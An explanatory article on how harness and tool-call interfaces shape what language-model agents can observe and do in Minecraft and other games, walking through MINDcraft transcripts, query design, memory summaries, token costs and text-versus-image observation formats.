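# Language-model agents in open-ended games: how the tool-call interface shapes what they can do

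## Background: language models, games and text commands

A language-model agent in a game is a computer player that uses a language model to write its moves as text. Language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini take in text, and often images, and produce text. They cannot press a key or move a mouse, so other software has to connect them to the game. That software searches the model's text for a command it can carry out, passes the command to the game and sends back a written account of what happened. The model then writes again, and this cycle can continue for hours or days.

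Researchers use games to study how language models handle long tasks, alone and in teams. Much of the work uses Minecraft, a game of building and survival. The results can be hard to interpret because every experiment tests the model together with the software connecting it to the game. An agent may leave a wall half built because its model is weak, or because it had no way to find out which blocks were missing.

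### How text becomes a move

Applications other than games also use this mechanism. Companies that offer language models document it as "tool use" or "function calling", and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it as a contract between an application and a model. The application's developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model only produces a structured request for one of them. The application's code runs the operation, and the result enters the conversation.

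OpenAI's *Function calling* gives an example about the weather in Paris. The model requests the temperature, and the application finds that it is 25 degrees. The application then sends the model the tool's description, the original question, the model's own request and the result. The model uses these to write its sentence about the weather. Resending earlier text is important in a long game because the model works from the text in its input. An event from an hour ago can affect its next move only if the software has kept a record of it in that input.

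Suppose an agent in Minecraft needs a pickaxe. The model writes !inventory, and the software returns a list of what the character carries, say three planks and two sticks. The model then writes !craftRecipe("wooden_pickaxe", 1). The software tries to make the character craft one and returns a line of text about the outcome.

Both of these are tool calls, which are structured requests, with a name and sometimes arguments, that software executes. A command is a tool call inside ordinary text. The exclamation mark at the start of a command comes from MINDcraft, an open-source platform for language-model players that White, Nottingham and colleagues present in *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025). The command !inventory is a query because it returns information without changing the game, while !craftRecipe is an action because it is meant to change the game. Microsoft's *Use the functions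 tool* makes much the same distinction for business software, between functions that retrieve data and functions that trigger actions. Some Minecraft agents write short programs instead of commands, each of which can contain many queries and actions.

The harness is all the software around the model: the prompt, the memory, the tools, the parser that extracts tool calls from the model's text, and the connection to the game. An agent is a language model that a harness runs repeatedly, passing it observations and carrying out the actions it writes. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. They divide H into an observation interface, a context manager (which assembles the model's input), a control loop, an action interface, a store for the state of the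 work, and a layer that checks and constrains what runs.

The interface is the part of the harness that determines what the agent can observe, what it can do, and what it is told afterwards. Guo and colleagues stress that proposing an action is different from executing it. In a game, for example, a model can issue a correctly written crafting command that fails because its character has no wood.

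The whole setting fits into one line of notation. Let s be the state of the game, meaning every block, creature, item and player in it. Let h be the history, the text that the harness has put into the model's input so far. One step is then:

a ~ π(h),  s′ ~ T(s, a),  o = O(s′, a)

Here π is the agent's policy, which produces a call a from the history alone. T is the game's transition rule, which turns the old state and the call into a new state s′. The sign ~ allows for chance in both the model's output and the game. O, which belongs to the interface, turns the new state and the call into the text o, which the harness adds to the history.

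A query does not change s, so it is useful only for the o it returns. (Minecraft runs in real time, so the state may still change while the model is writing.) An action is meant to change s, but the agent learns whether it did only through o. If O leaves out an error message, the agent may carry on as if the action had worked.

Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of the state. This is normal in Minecraft, for people as well as programs. With several agents, T takes all their actions together, while each agent has its own O and its own history. If one agent has seen a chest that another has not, it has to share that knowledge by message or through a common record. White and colleagues regard partial observability as necessary for testing whether agents can reason about what their teammates know.

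### What makes a game open-ended

In ordinary usage, an "open-ended" game is one that offers players freedom and variety. Minecraft, unlike chess, has no fixed board or fixed way to win. It sets no goal that a player must reach, so someone can spend a year building a cathedral without ever fighting a monster. It also generates each new world from a number called the seed, so a route that worked in one world is of little use in the next.

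Researchers have tried to define open-endedness more strictly. According to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Learnable means that a longer history makes later products easier to predict. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is not open-ended in this sense, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, even if each is new. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes one. It defines an environment as open-ended if an agent can keep improving only by continuing to acquire useful information, at a rate that does not fall toward zero.

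The looser sense is enough for most game experiments, which use an open-ended game but give the agent a definite task, such as baking a cake or copying a blueprint, so that researchers can score its performance. Other games are only partly open-ended. NetHack, an old dungeon game, generates new levels each time but has a fixed ending. GPT-6 Astra reached that ending through a text terminal in September 2026, as Kenny reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026).

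### The Minecraft rules that recur

A Minecraft world is made of blocks of materials such as dirt, stone, wood and ore, most of them one-metre cubes. Players break blocks, collect what drops and place it elsewhere. They carry items in an inventory with limited space. Many blocks require the right tool. Players can get wood from a tree with their bare hands, but they need at least a stone pickaxe to get anything from iron ore and at least an iron pickaxe for diamond ore.

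Players craft tools by combining items according to recipes, and the recipes depend on one another. One log gives four planks. Four planks make a crafting table, a block that the player sets down and must stand near to use, and which is needed for larger recipes. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks, and two planks make four sticks. A first pickaxe therefore takes nine planks, including four for the table, so the player needs three logs. The player must also make and place the table before crafting the pickaxe, however many planks they have.

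The next step is to build a furnace from eight blocks of stone. The furnace cooks food and smelts iron ore into ingots, and it needs fuel such as coal or wood. Three ingots and two more sticks make an iron pickaxe, which lets a player mine diamonds. A request for a single item can therefore require many steps, any of which may fail.

Players on the same server talk through a text chat. The people who run a server can also type server commands, which can, for example, move a player instantly to another place. These are separate from the commands that a language model writes to its harness, though both may appear in the same chat window.

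A character starts with 20 points of health and loses them to monsters, falls, lava, drowning and hunger. At zero it dies, drops its inventory and reappears (respawns) at its spawn point, either a default place in the world or the last bed it slept in. It has about five minutes to fetch the dropped items before they vanish. A single accident can undo many hours of work. In a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra stored its best items in a chest, and a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the agent's bed. The agent then spent several hours just farming potatoes (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, September 2026). The difficulty setting also affects how results compare, because Peaceful removes most of the danger and monsters do less damage on Easy than on Normal or Hard.

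Although Minecraft has no compulsory goal, it has a customary end point, the Ender Dragon. The way there leads through three dimensions:

1. In the Overworld, where everyone starts, players gather tools and food and build an obsidian portal to the Nether, a region full of lava.
2. In the Nether they find a fortress and kill blazes, whose rods they grind into powder. They also need pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport.
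3. Powder and pearls combine into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure in the Overworld, and eyes in all twelve frames of the portal there open the way to the End.
4. In the End they fight the dragon, which keeps recovering its health from ten crystals on top of tall pillars until someone destroys them.

Killing the dragon opens an exit portal that leads to the closing credits, after which the player can keep playing. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, count thirteen dependent steps from bare hands to the dragon.

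### Mineflayer

Many language-model agents reach the game through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters. A program that uses it logs in to a server under a username, much as a human player's copy of the game does, but needs no screen. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the developers' introduction to the library, lists what such a program can do: track creatures, search for blocks, move, fight, manage an inventory, craft, use chests, dig, build and chat. One of its sample programs, a dozen or so lines long, repeats whatever other players type. It uses no language model, and people write all kinds of Mineflayer bots without one.

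Anyone can add plugins. The pathfinder plugin finds a route to a given location and walks the character there. Other plugins make the character eat when it is hungry, or pick the right tool for a block.

The library does not plan, so the language model or whoever wrote the harness must decide what to do and in what order. But with pathfinder, an agent needs only the coordinates of the far side of a ravine to get round it, where a person would have to find a way by eye. Faldor and colleagues also point out that Mineflayer gives exact information about surrounding blocks and creatures, including ore behind solid rock that no human player could see. How much of this information reaches the model depends on the harness's interface.

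### From keyboard control to teams of language models

Earlier research trained agents to use the same controls as people. The MineRL project (2019) released recordings of human play and ran a competition in which agents had to obtain a diamond. Video PreTraining (2022) learned keyboard and mouse control from online videos and got as far as making diamond tools. Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system, learned to collect diamonds without human examples through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and repeating those that brought reward.

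Learning this way was slow. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (April 2025) reports that Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers gave Dreamer a point for each of twelve steps on the way to a diamond, such as making planks, building a furnace and mining iron. They reset the world every half hour so that the system would learn general rules rather than one landscape. In the same article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who worked on a separate system that learned from videos, named the Ender Dragon as the bigger target still ahead.

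The training text of language models already contains a great deal about Minecraft, including recipes, so the models need not learn by trial and error that a pickaxe requires sticks. However, they lack a way to move in the game, so from 2023 researchers had the model plan or write code and left the movement to other software. Voyager, for instance, wrote Mineflayer programs and kept them in a growing library of skills. Later projects used teams of agents, including Project Sid in 2024, which simulated whole societies, and MINDcraft in 2025.

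By October 2026, language-model agents had finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon. Faldor and colleagues mention two community projects that had recently done this. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools, on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planner with a model that selects actions, on Peaceful difficulty and in a world with a fixed seed. Faldor and colleagues' team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents then killed the dragon on Easy difficulty in a random world, using programs the agents had written themselves.

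Failures in studies from 2023 to 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do now. White and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old. The October win still relied on code, with Mineflayer supplying exact positions and routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

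## One turn: from prompt to command to game reply

MINDcraft has four main parts. A server starts and manages the agents. A loop in each agent handles messages from people and other agents. A library holds 47 commands, including queries. The last part builds the prompt and sends it to the language model the user has chosen. White and colleagues wanted to measure cooperation, so they worked hard on the library to keep agents from failing over JavaScript syntax or bugs in Mineflayer. An agent's score on their tasks therefore reflects a good deal of help from the library.

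A turn begins when a message arrives. In the benchmark tasks, the harness sends the first message, an instruction to start talking to teammates and to share resources and skills. Later messages come from teammates, or from the game in reply to the agent's last call. The command !goal sets an aim, and the harness then keeps prompting the model to work towards it, even if no one writes to the agent.

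### What the model reads

The harness assembles a new prompt for every turn. MINDcraft's template opens with the agent's name, its goal and the items it starts with, followed by general instructions. It then gives a summary of older events, the character's stats (such as its location and health), its inventory, the command documentation, a few worked examples and, finally, the recent conversation.

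Several of the instructions address the risk that a model trained to chat may write "On my way!" without including a command, which leaves the character where it is. The template shows this wrong reply next to the right one, which has the same sentence with !goToPlayer at the end. The cooking prompt also includes an instruction to write a single tab if the model has nothing to say or do, because the model must produce some output whenever the harness calls it.

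The command documentation lists each command's name, purpose, arguments and argument types. !craftRecipe takes the item's name, which is a string (a piece of text), and a number. The number is easy to get wrong. The documentation includes a warning that it is how many times to carry out the recipe, so !craftRecipe("oak_planks", 2) uses two logs and yields eight planks.

The worked examples are short conversations in which an agent uses commands properly. MINDcraft inserts only those that most resemble the current conversation, and it finds them with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

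sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common, so an agent discussing a bookshelf should receive an example about crafting and none about building walls.

A model can also learn mistakes from examples. The crafting example that White and colleagues print ends with !craftItem, but their list of commands has !craftRecipe instead. Earlier in the example, the agent writes !inventory and then states in the same message that it has ten oak logs, before the game could have replied. A model that copied this pattern would make up the contents of its inventory.

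Most of this material is sent again on every turn. According to the MINDcraft guide for Lemonade Server, a program for running language models on one's own computer, MINDcraft tends to send a very large context repeatedly. This can make each turn slow on a home computer, and Minecraft's monsters can attack while the model is still processing.

### From the reply to the game

Suppose the model writes "Let me check what I have !inventory". The harness searches this text for an exclamation mark followed by a command's name and, if the command takes arguments, a pair of brackets. If it finds no command, it treats the reply as speech only. If it finds one, it uses the command documentation to check that the name exists and that the call has the right number and types of arguments. A call that fails these checks can produce an error message without reaching the game.

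A valid call runs a function that uses Mineflayer. *mindcraft-ce Local Implementation Insights* (2026), a developer's notes on the code, gives some detail on this step in Mindcraft CE, an experimental fork (a separately developed copy) of MINDcraft. The fork keeps the functions for queries, which only read the world, in one file and the functions for actions, which change it, in another. Only one action can run at a time. Long actions have a time limit and check for a request to stop as they run. Without such limits, a character that could not get past a fence might keep trying while its model waited for a reply.

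When the function ends, the harness appends the function's messages to the history. In the paper's transcripts, replies to actions appear under the heading "Code output". One call can produce several lines, such as one for arriving somewhere and another for picking something up.

Put together from the paper's description and transcripts, and much simplified, the procedure is:

```
memory  ← empty              # summary of older events
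history ← empty              # recent messages, word for word

when a message arrives:
    append the message to history
    repeat:
        if about 15 steps have passed since the last summary:
            memory ← SUMMARISE(memory, oldest part of history)
            remove that part from history

        examples ← stored examples most similar to history
        prompt   ← instructions, goal, memory, stats, inventory,
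                   command documentation, examples, history
        reply    ← MODEL(prompt)
        append reply to history

        call ← FIND_COMMAND(reply)
        if there is no call:
            deliver reply as speech
            leave the loop and wait for the next message

        if the name or the arguments are wrong:
            result ← error message
        else if the call is a query:
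            result ← READ_WORLD(call)
        else:
            result ← RUN_ACTION(call)   # with a time limit
        append result to history
```

The sketch assumes one command per reply, but models sometimes write more. White and colleagues do not describe what MINDcraft does then. In the histories they print, each of the agent's own messages contains at most one command, and any command comes at the end. The harness may therefore cut off everything after the first command, though the transcripts don't confirm this.

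Messages from teammates look different. One contains seven commands, some with no space before the text that follows, as in "!inventoryTo craft a bookshelf". Between commands, the sender comments on results, such as the crafting plan it has just requested. The most likely explanation is that the sender took several turns and the harness joined them into one message.

### A mushroom stew, call by call

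One of the printed transcripts shows an agent named Jill making a mushroom stew. Jill and a teammate, Andy, have to make the stew and a cooked rabbit and put both into one character's inventory. White and colleagues generated their dataset with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and kept only the successful cooking runs, 103 out of 635, so the example shows the loop when it works.

At the start, Jill's summarised memory lists a cooked rabbit, a brown mushroom and a bowl, along with a red mushroom that Andy has yet to give her. Andy then writes that he has handed it over and asks about the stew, so according to the text, Jill now has everything she needs to make it.

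The model calls !craftRecipe("mushroom_stew", 1). The game replies that Jill lacks the resources for the stew, which requires one brown mushroom, one red mushroom and one bowl. The reply lists the whole recipe without identifying the missing item, so it doesn't show whether, for example, Jill has lost the bowl or the red mushroom is still on the ground.

The model writes that it still needs a brown mushroom, asks Andy for help and, in the same message, calls !searchForBlock("brown_mushroom", 64). The command searches within a range of 64 and walks the character to what it finds. The reply gives the mushroom's coordinates and confirms that Jill has reached them. An empty message then arrives from Andy, perhaps because his model wrote the tab that stands for silence.

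The model next calls !collectBlocks("brown_mushroom", 1), and the game replies that one mushroom was collected. The model then repeats its first call word for word. This time the game reports a successful craft and one mushroom stew in the inventory.

The stew worked once Jill had picked up a brown mushroom, so that was very probably the missing item, and the summarised memory was wrong about it. The template has a place for the current inventory, which would have shown the model what was missing, but the printed transcript omits it, so the model may have read the answer there or guessed. A reply such as "missing: 1 brown_mushroom" would have made guessing unnecessary. The software can produce such a reply, because another MINDcraft command, !getCraftingPlan, lists what is missing.

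Once it has the stew, the model tries to start a conversation with Andy and receives a refusal because the two are already in one. The same refusal appears at the top of the transcript, so the model has repeated a mistake that was still in its input. Andy answers anyway and asks for the food. Jill's last reply contains two commands, one to give him the rabbit and one to give him the stew. If MINDcraft keeps only the first command in a reply, Andy got the rabbit and Jill had to offer the stew again. The paper uses this last reply as a training example, so a model trained on it could learn to write a second command that never runs.

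### Text commands and native function calling

MINDcraft has to find its commands inside ordinary prose. With native function calling, which OpenAI's weather example illustrates, the model returns each call as a separate object. The developer describes every tool in a schema, a formal statement of its name, its arguments and their types. In that form, !craftRecipe("bread", 1) looks roughly like this:

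```
{"name": "craftRecipe",
 "arguments": {"recipe_name": "bread", "num": 1}}
```

The arguments have names, so their order no longer matters. OpenAI also offers a strict setting that prevents the model from producing text that would break the schema. With it, a call cannot omit a required argument, put a word where a number belongs, or, if the schema lists the permitted items, name an item that isn't on the list. Several calls in one reply can be told apart because each has its own identifier and result.

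None of this would have helped Jill with the first attempt at the stew, because no schema contains what a character is carrying.

Text commands work with any model that can write, including small ones not trained to call functions, so they suit a platform meant for arbitrary models. They also let the agent talk and act in one line. But a text search cannot easily distinguish using a command from mentioning it, so an agent that writes "I could use !stop here" may trigger the command by accident.

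Teammates also read these lines, but they don't see the game's reply to the command. In another of the paper's transcripts, Andy and Jill are making a carrot on a stick, and Andy ends a message with a !givePlayer command for a fishing rod. Jill's model thanks him, says it now has everything and tries to craft, but the attempt fails. The rod had probably not arrived yet, since a later inventory query shows it. The model had mistaken the command to hand over the rod for a completed delivery. A harness that kept calls out of the chat would prevent this particular mistake, though Andy could still announce a delivery too early in plain words.

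Native calls limit how a harness can shorten the history. If it keeps only the last few messages, the cut may separate a call from its result, and the model's provider rejects a history that contains one without the other. The developer documentation for Drupal, a website management system that also supports AI agents, describes this problem. Drupal avoids it by keeping or dropping a call and its results together. In MINDcraft's plain text, a cut in the wrong place causes no error, but the remaining history may show that the model reached some coordinates without showing why it went there.

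*mindcraft-ce Local Implementation Insights* describes a similarly strict format, which the developer chose for a small project of their own. The model must return typed data that matches a schema, and every tool result has fields for success, status, message and duration. The notes do not measure whether agents finish more tasks with this format.

### Behaviour that needs no model

A language model can take several seconds to reply, which is too slow when a character is drowning. Minecraft harnesses therefore often include reflexes, such as eating when hungry or dodging an attack. In MINDcraft these are called modes, and they keep checking the surroundings and respond without calling the model. The model can list the modes with !modes and switch them on or off with !setMode. The command !stay keeps the character in place and pauses all modes.

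In the notation of the previous section, a mode changes the state s without a call a from the model. Between two turns the character may have moved, fought or used up an item, and the model receives this information only if the harness includes it in the next observation. MINDcraft appears to have a place for it, since one transcript contains a system message with the heading "Recent behaviors log", although nothing is listed below the heading.

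Modes also make results harder to interpret. If a character survives a night among monsters, the reason may be a few lines of ordinary code rather than the language model's decisions.

### Memory and context compaction

The conversation grows with each turn, while a model's input has a fixed maximum. Replacing a long history with a shorter summary is called context compaction. MINDcraft does this about every 15 steps, by asking the model to merge its old summary with the recent conversation:

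m′ = S(m, c)

Here m is the old summary, c is the part of the conversation about to be removed, and S is a call to the language model. The standard instruction is to keep the result within 500 characters and leave out stats and inventory, which have their own places in the prompt. Jill's model listed its items anyway, which is where the non-existent brown mushroom came from. The summary may have been correct when the model wrote it, but an inventory changes within seconds, while a summary stays the same until the next one replaces it.

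Each summary builds on the one before, so old facts are rewritten many times. If, for illustration, each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten rewrites, or about 150 steps. Runs in the paper's building dataset average about 110 steps, enough for seven summaries, so a chest's location from the first minutes could easily be lost.

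Other software keeps the original text available. Mindcraft CE moves old conversation to a separate record once it has summarised it. AgentScope, a general framework for building agents, can start compaction at a set number of messages. Separately, when a tool result exceeds 80,000 characters, AgentScope by default saves the full text to a file and leaves only the beginning, the end and the file's location in the prompt. The agent can still recover the omitted text, provided that the model recognises that it is needed and opens the file.

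Even a better summary provides no way to detect its errors. Guo and colleagues point out that methods that only improve the model's input cannot detect when a task has gone off course, because that takes feedback from the environment. Jill got that feedback when the game refused the craft command.

### How much each part of the prompt matters

White and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them, a method called ablation. They ran the crafting tasks with Llama 3.3 70B and the full prompt, then without memory, without the worked examples and without communication between the agents.

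| Prompt | Crafting tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full | 36% |
| Without memory | 12% |
| Without examples | 12% |
| Without communication | 0% |

Removing either the memory or the examples cut the success rate from 36% to 12%. The test probably covered only 25 tasks, because all four figures are multiples of 4% and the 36% matches the model's score in a breakdown of 25 crafting tasks elsewhere in the paper. The percentages would then stand for nine, three, three and zero tasks. With so few tasks, a gap of nine to three or wider would appear in about one comparison in ten even if removing the memory made no real difference. The same model completed only 16% of the crafting tasks in the paper's main results, so the choice of tasks alone can change the score a lot.

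The result for memory is also a little surprising, because crafting runs in the paper's dataset average 19 steps, typically long enough for only one summary. Perhaps agents that struggled took many more steps and relied more on their summaries. Building takes far more steps and would have tested memory better, but the ablation covers only crafting.

The zero for communication is much less likely to be due to chance, and the design of the tasks largely explains it. The agents start with different materials and sometimes without the recipe, so they have to find out what the others have and exchange items. An agent that cannot ask for the missing books will rarely finish a bookshelf, even if the rest of its prompt is good.

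The ablation tests only one model, and newer models have long been more capable. Current models have much more training in calling tools, so they may need the examples less. A model that can take in a longer history may also complete a short crafting task without a summary.

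## Queries: what an agent sees only when it asks

A harness can either describe the game in every prompt or give the model queries it can call for information. MINDcraft relies mostly on queries, which White and colleagues chose because they keep the prompt short and free of irrelevant detail, such as a list of nearby flowers when the agent is smelting iron.

These are the queries that matter most in their tasks:

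| Query | What it returns |
|---|---|
| !stats | The character's location, health and hunger, and the time of day |
| !inventory | The items the character carries and wears |
| !nearbyBlocks | The types of block nearby |
| !entities | The players and creatures nearby |
| !viewChest | The contents of the nearest chest |
| !craftable | The items the character could craft with what it carries |
| !getCraftingPlan | The steps and missing materials for a chosen item |
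| !checkBlueprintLevel | The blocks still missing from one level of a building |

MINDcraft has no query that returns what a teammate is carrying. An agent also can't query the location of the nearest oak before deciding whether to go, because !searchForBlock reports the coordinates only as it walks the character there.

In practice the design is mixed, since MINDcraft's prompt template also has places for the stats and the inventory.

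*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, instead sends the agent a text description of the state at every step. In Minecraft, this description covers the biome (the type of landscape), time of day, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment and inventory. An agent in MINDcraft would need three queries to learn nearly all of this.

### What asking costs

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose a prompt contains B tokens before any description of the game, and a full description takes S tokens. An agent that receives the description with each of its N actions reads

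N × (B + S)

tokens. An agent that has to ask needs an extra model call for each of its q queries. Every call includes the rest of the prompt again, so this agent reads about

(N + q) × B

tokens, plus the replies. Leaving the replies aside, the totals are equal when q/N = S/B.

For an agent that takes 20 actions with a 4,000-token prompt, adding a 700-token description to the prompt each time uses 94,000 tokens in total. Having the agent query for the description instead uses 92,000 tokens with three queries and 120,000 with ten, so querying saves tokens here only if the agent makes three queries or fewer.

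Asking looks even worse when the rest of the prompt is long. The agents that Faldor and colleagues ran processed about 1.35 billion input tokens in roughly 24,000 model calls, or about 56,000 per call. At that length, one extra call uses as many input tokens as 80 descriptions of 700 tokens each. Caching lowers the price of an extra call, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and 91% of the agents' input tokens came from a cache. The agents could also avoid many extra calls by writing a single program that checks several things and returns one line.

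Queries make more sense for bulky information that an agent rarely needs, such as a complete blueprint. An inventory may take only 60 tokens and matters at nearly every step of a crafting task, so a harness can always send it with little waste.

Each query also takes time. One example task in White and colleagues' appendix gives two agents 300 seconds to make a stone pickaxe. If each query requires a three-second model call, ten queries take 30 of those seconds.

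Query replies can also go out of date, because they stay in the history while the game moves on, whereas a description sent with every prompt is current when the model starts to write. MINDcraft's inventory replies carry no time, so the model can judge their age only by their place in the conversation. Any notes that an agent keeps can go out of date in the same way. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tests a harness that combines a new observation each turn with a written memory. The harness's prompt includes a warning that "memory may be stale" and an instruction to read the observation first.

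An agent also has to suspect something before it can ask about it. A model that does not expect a zombie has no particular reason to call !entities. MINDcraft's modes handle some of these cases without the model, but they can't alert an agent when a teammate puts the missing ingredient in a chest.

Even a correct and timely reply may have no effect on what the model writes next. In the transcript about the carrot on a stick, Jill's model first writes that it has a fishing rod and some carrots. It then calls !inventory, which returns one plank and one piece of string, and corrects itself. A little later, Andy offers a carrot. Jill's model checks again and gets the same two items, but this time it writes that it now has a carrot too.

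### A crafting plan for one inventory

What a query covers can push an agent towards a particular plan. White and colleagues print a failed run in which Andy and Jill, both using Llama 3.3 70B, have to make a bookshelf, which needs six planks and three books. Jill first tells Andy that it has a book and some planks. Andy's inventory shows four planks and two books.

Both agents then call !getCraftingPlan("bookshelf", 1). The query compares the recipe with the inventory of the agent that calls it. For each ingredient, it computes

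missing = max(0, needed − carried by this agent)

whereas the team needs to know

missing = max(0, needed − carried by all agents together).

For Andy, the difference is large:

| Ingredient | Needed | Andy | Jill | Missing for Andy alone | Missing for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oak planks | 6 | 4 | "some" | 2 | 0 if Jill has at least 2 |

The query breaks the missing book and two planks down into raw materials. A book takes three sheets of paper and one piece of leather, the paper takes three sugar canes, and the leather takes four rabbit hides. The reply therefore starts with the one oak log, three sugar canes and four rabbit hides that Andy is missing, and ends with the recipe for the bookshelf itself. Players usually get leather from cows, but the plan is based on crafting recipes, so it lists rabbit hides.

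Andy responds that "we" are missing a few things, although the query's reply covered only Andy, and goes to look for oak logs. Jill proposes getting six more planks and three more books, which is the whole recipe, as if the two had nothing. Andy then suggests that Jill search for sugar cane, although Jill has had the last book they need from the start. Andy collects six logs, enough for 24 planks.

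White and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents, which misread the plan and did not understand that they could share. This explanation is fair but incomplete. According to the command's documentation, the analysis uses the bot's own inventory, and Jill had mentioned the book. But the command's reply made the mistake easy, because it listed materials to gather without pointing to the teammate.

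In another of their transcripts, an agent avoids this mistake. Jill runs the same query for a bookshelf, decides that they need planks and books and "not those other items", and asks Andy for exactly four planks and two books. The attempt then runs into trouble over the handover. Two transcripts can't show how often agents follow the plan too literally, and White and colleagues give no rate.

If the query counted everyone's items, it would fix the bookshelf plan, but the agents would no longer need to talk to find out who has what, which the benchmark is meant to test. A smaller change would preserve that test. The reply could begin "Counting only your own items, you are short of one book and two planks" and mention the sugar cane only in response to a further query. An agent that reads this is more likely to ask a teammate for a book.

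Searches have a similar limit. In a failed cooking run, Andy needed sugar cane for a cake, found none within 64 blocks, and then tried 128. A teammate, Bob, had already collected it. The search covered only the ground, so it could not show that the sugar cane was in Bob's inventory.

### Thirty coordinates to place one block

!checkBlueprintLevel has the opposite fault of returning too much. In the construction tasks, it compares one level of the building with the blueprint and lists every block that is missing or wrong. In a transcript from White and colleagues, an agent places a piece of terracotta, checks level 1 and receives about thirty lines, each with a material and three coordinates. The agent acts on the first line by walking to that position and placing another piece of terracotta, then starts a chat with its teammate.

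Each line takes roughly 20 tokens, so the reply has about 600. This would be acceptable once, but the worked example in the prompt shows an agent placing one door and immediately checking the level again. The reply in that example is short, since the door was the only thing missing. With n blocks missing, an agent that checks before placing each one receives

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

lines in all. For thirty blocks this comes to 465 lines, or about 9,300 tokens, and the harness sends each reply again on later turns until it summarises the history.

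Much of the text is repetition. Every line gives the same height, because the query concerns a single level. Five lines describe a straight row of stone and could be shortened to "stone from X 156 to 160 at Z −168". The query could also return only the few missing blocks nearest to the character, with a count of the rest. The agent would still know how much work remained, which it needs to know to divide the work with a teammate.

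### Text, images and maps

White and colleagues tried adding images to the information their Minecraft agents receive, and found in early tests that this made no dramatic difference. They did not evaluate this rigorously and give no numbers. They tentatively suggest that models which take images have seen too little complex reasoning in training.

Park and colleagues measured the effect in other games. They first had to turn each game into text, and how they did so depended on what the game's software exposes. For Pokémon Red, they read the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the original console, and wrote out the map as a grid of symbols with lists of objects, creatures and items. For Stardew Valley, a farming game, a modding tool exports the state as structured data and the harness rewrites it in words. For Super Mario, the text lists the positions and sizes of obstacles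 and enemies.

Five of their games have a text description that a perfect reader could derive entirely from the screenshot. They compared text, screenshots and both together in these games. All five models they tested had a worse average rank with screenshots alone. GPT-4o scored 81.4 out of 100 in Stardew Valley with text, 0 with screenshots and 41.9 with both.

Adding a screenshot to the text had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 16.7 to 33.3 in Street Fighter III, where the fighters' exact postures are hard to put into words. It lowered GPT-4o's score from 85.3 to 53.5 in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game that is mostly dialogue. Some of these scores come from as few as three trials, and the models are now old. Park and colleagues left Minecraft out of the comparison because their set-up doesn't provide a view from the character's position.

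Text has an advantage in such a test because the harness takes Mario's coordinates directly from the game, while a model given a screenshot must first find Mario in it. The results therefore reflect how well those models read screenshots more than how much information a screenshot contains.

The form of the text can matter as much as the choice between text and images. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested three ways of presenting Craftax, a two-dimensional game of survival and crafting on nine floors. One is the game's own picture. Another is the game's original text output, which lists the 99 squares around the character by their coordinates, with an entry such as "0, -1: tree" for a tree directly above. At about seven tokens an entry, this list comes to the 700 tokens assumed in the earlier count. The last is a grid with one symbol per square, which they call glyphs. The middle of such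 a grid looks like this, where ↑ is the character, ♣ a tree and · grass:

```
♣ · ♣ · ·
· · ↑ · ·
♣ · · · ·
```

The model can see from the layout that a tree is directly in front of the character. With the list, it has to find the right entry among 99 and work out the positions from the numbers.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran five episodes with each format. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with the list. The grid also gave the best average for the two other models they tried, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The grid and the list are both text, so whether Sol did better with text or with pictures depended on which text format the researchers used.

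Layout may not explain the whole gap. The text around the grid also gives the character's absolute row and column, which the original list lacks, and the harness in this test prompts the model to record landmarks by row and column. An agent with the list may therefore have been unable to record where it had left its crafting table. But the grid also omits some information, because grass and paths share a symbol and a creature hides the ground beneath it.

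A further comparison used five models and four games from BALROG, an older test suite. Most of BALROG's original descriptions list objects by distance and direction. Replacing them with grids raised 12 of the 20 average scores, left five unchanged and lowered three. All five models improved in Crafter, the simpler game on which Craftax builds. The Craftax result is therefore less likely to be specific to one harness, though a grid doesn't help in every case.

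Minecraft is three-dimensional, so a flat grid can show only one layer at a time, such as one level of a blueprint. The missing blocks in the transcript above all lie in an 11-by-5 area, so a grid of 55 symbols and a short legend could replace the thirty lines of coordinates.

### What a program can see and a player cannot

Text from a programming interface can also include things that no screenshot would show, such as ore behind rock, which Mineflayer reports. A Minecraft server sends this data because the ordinary game needs it to draw the scene, but the game shows the player only the surfaces in view. PrismarineJS advertises that a Mineflayer program can find any block in milliseconds.

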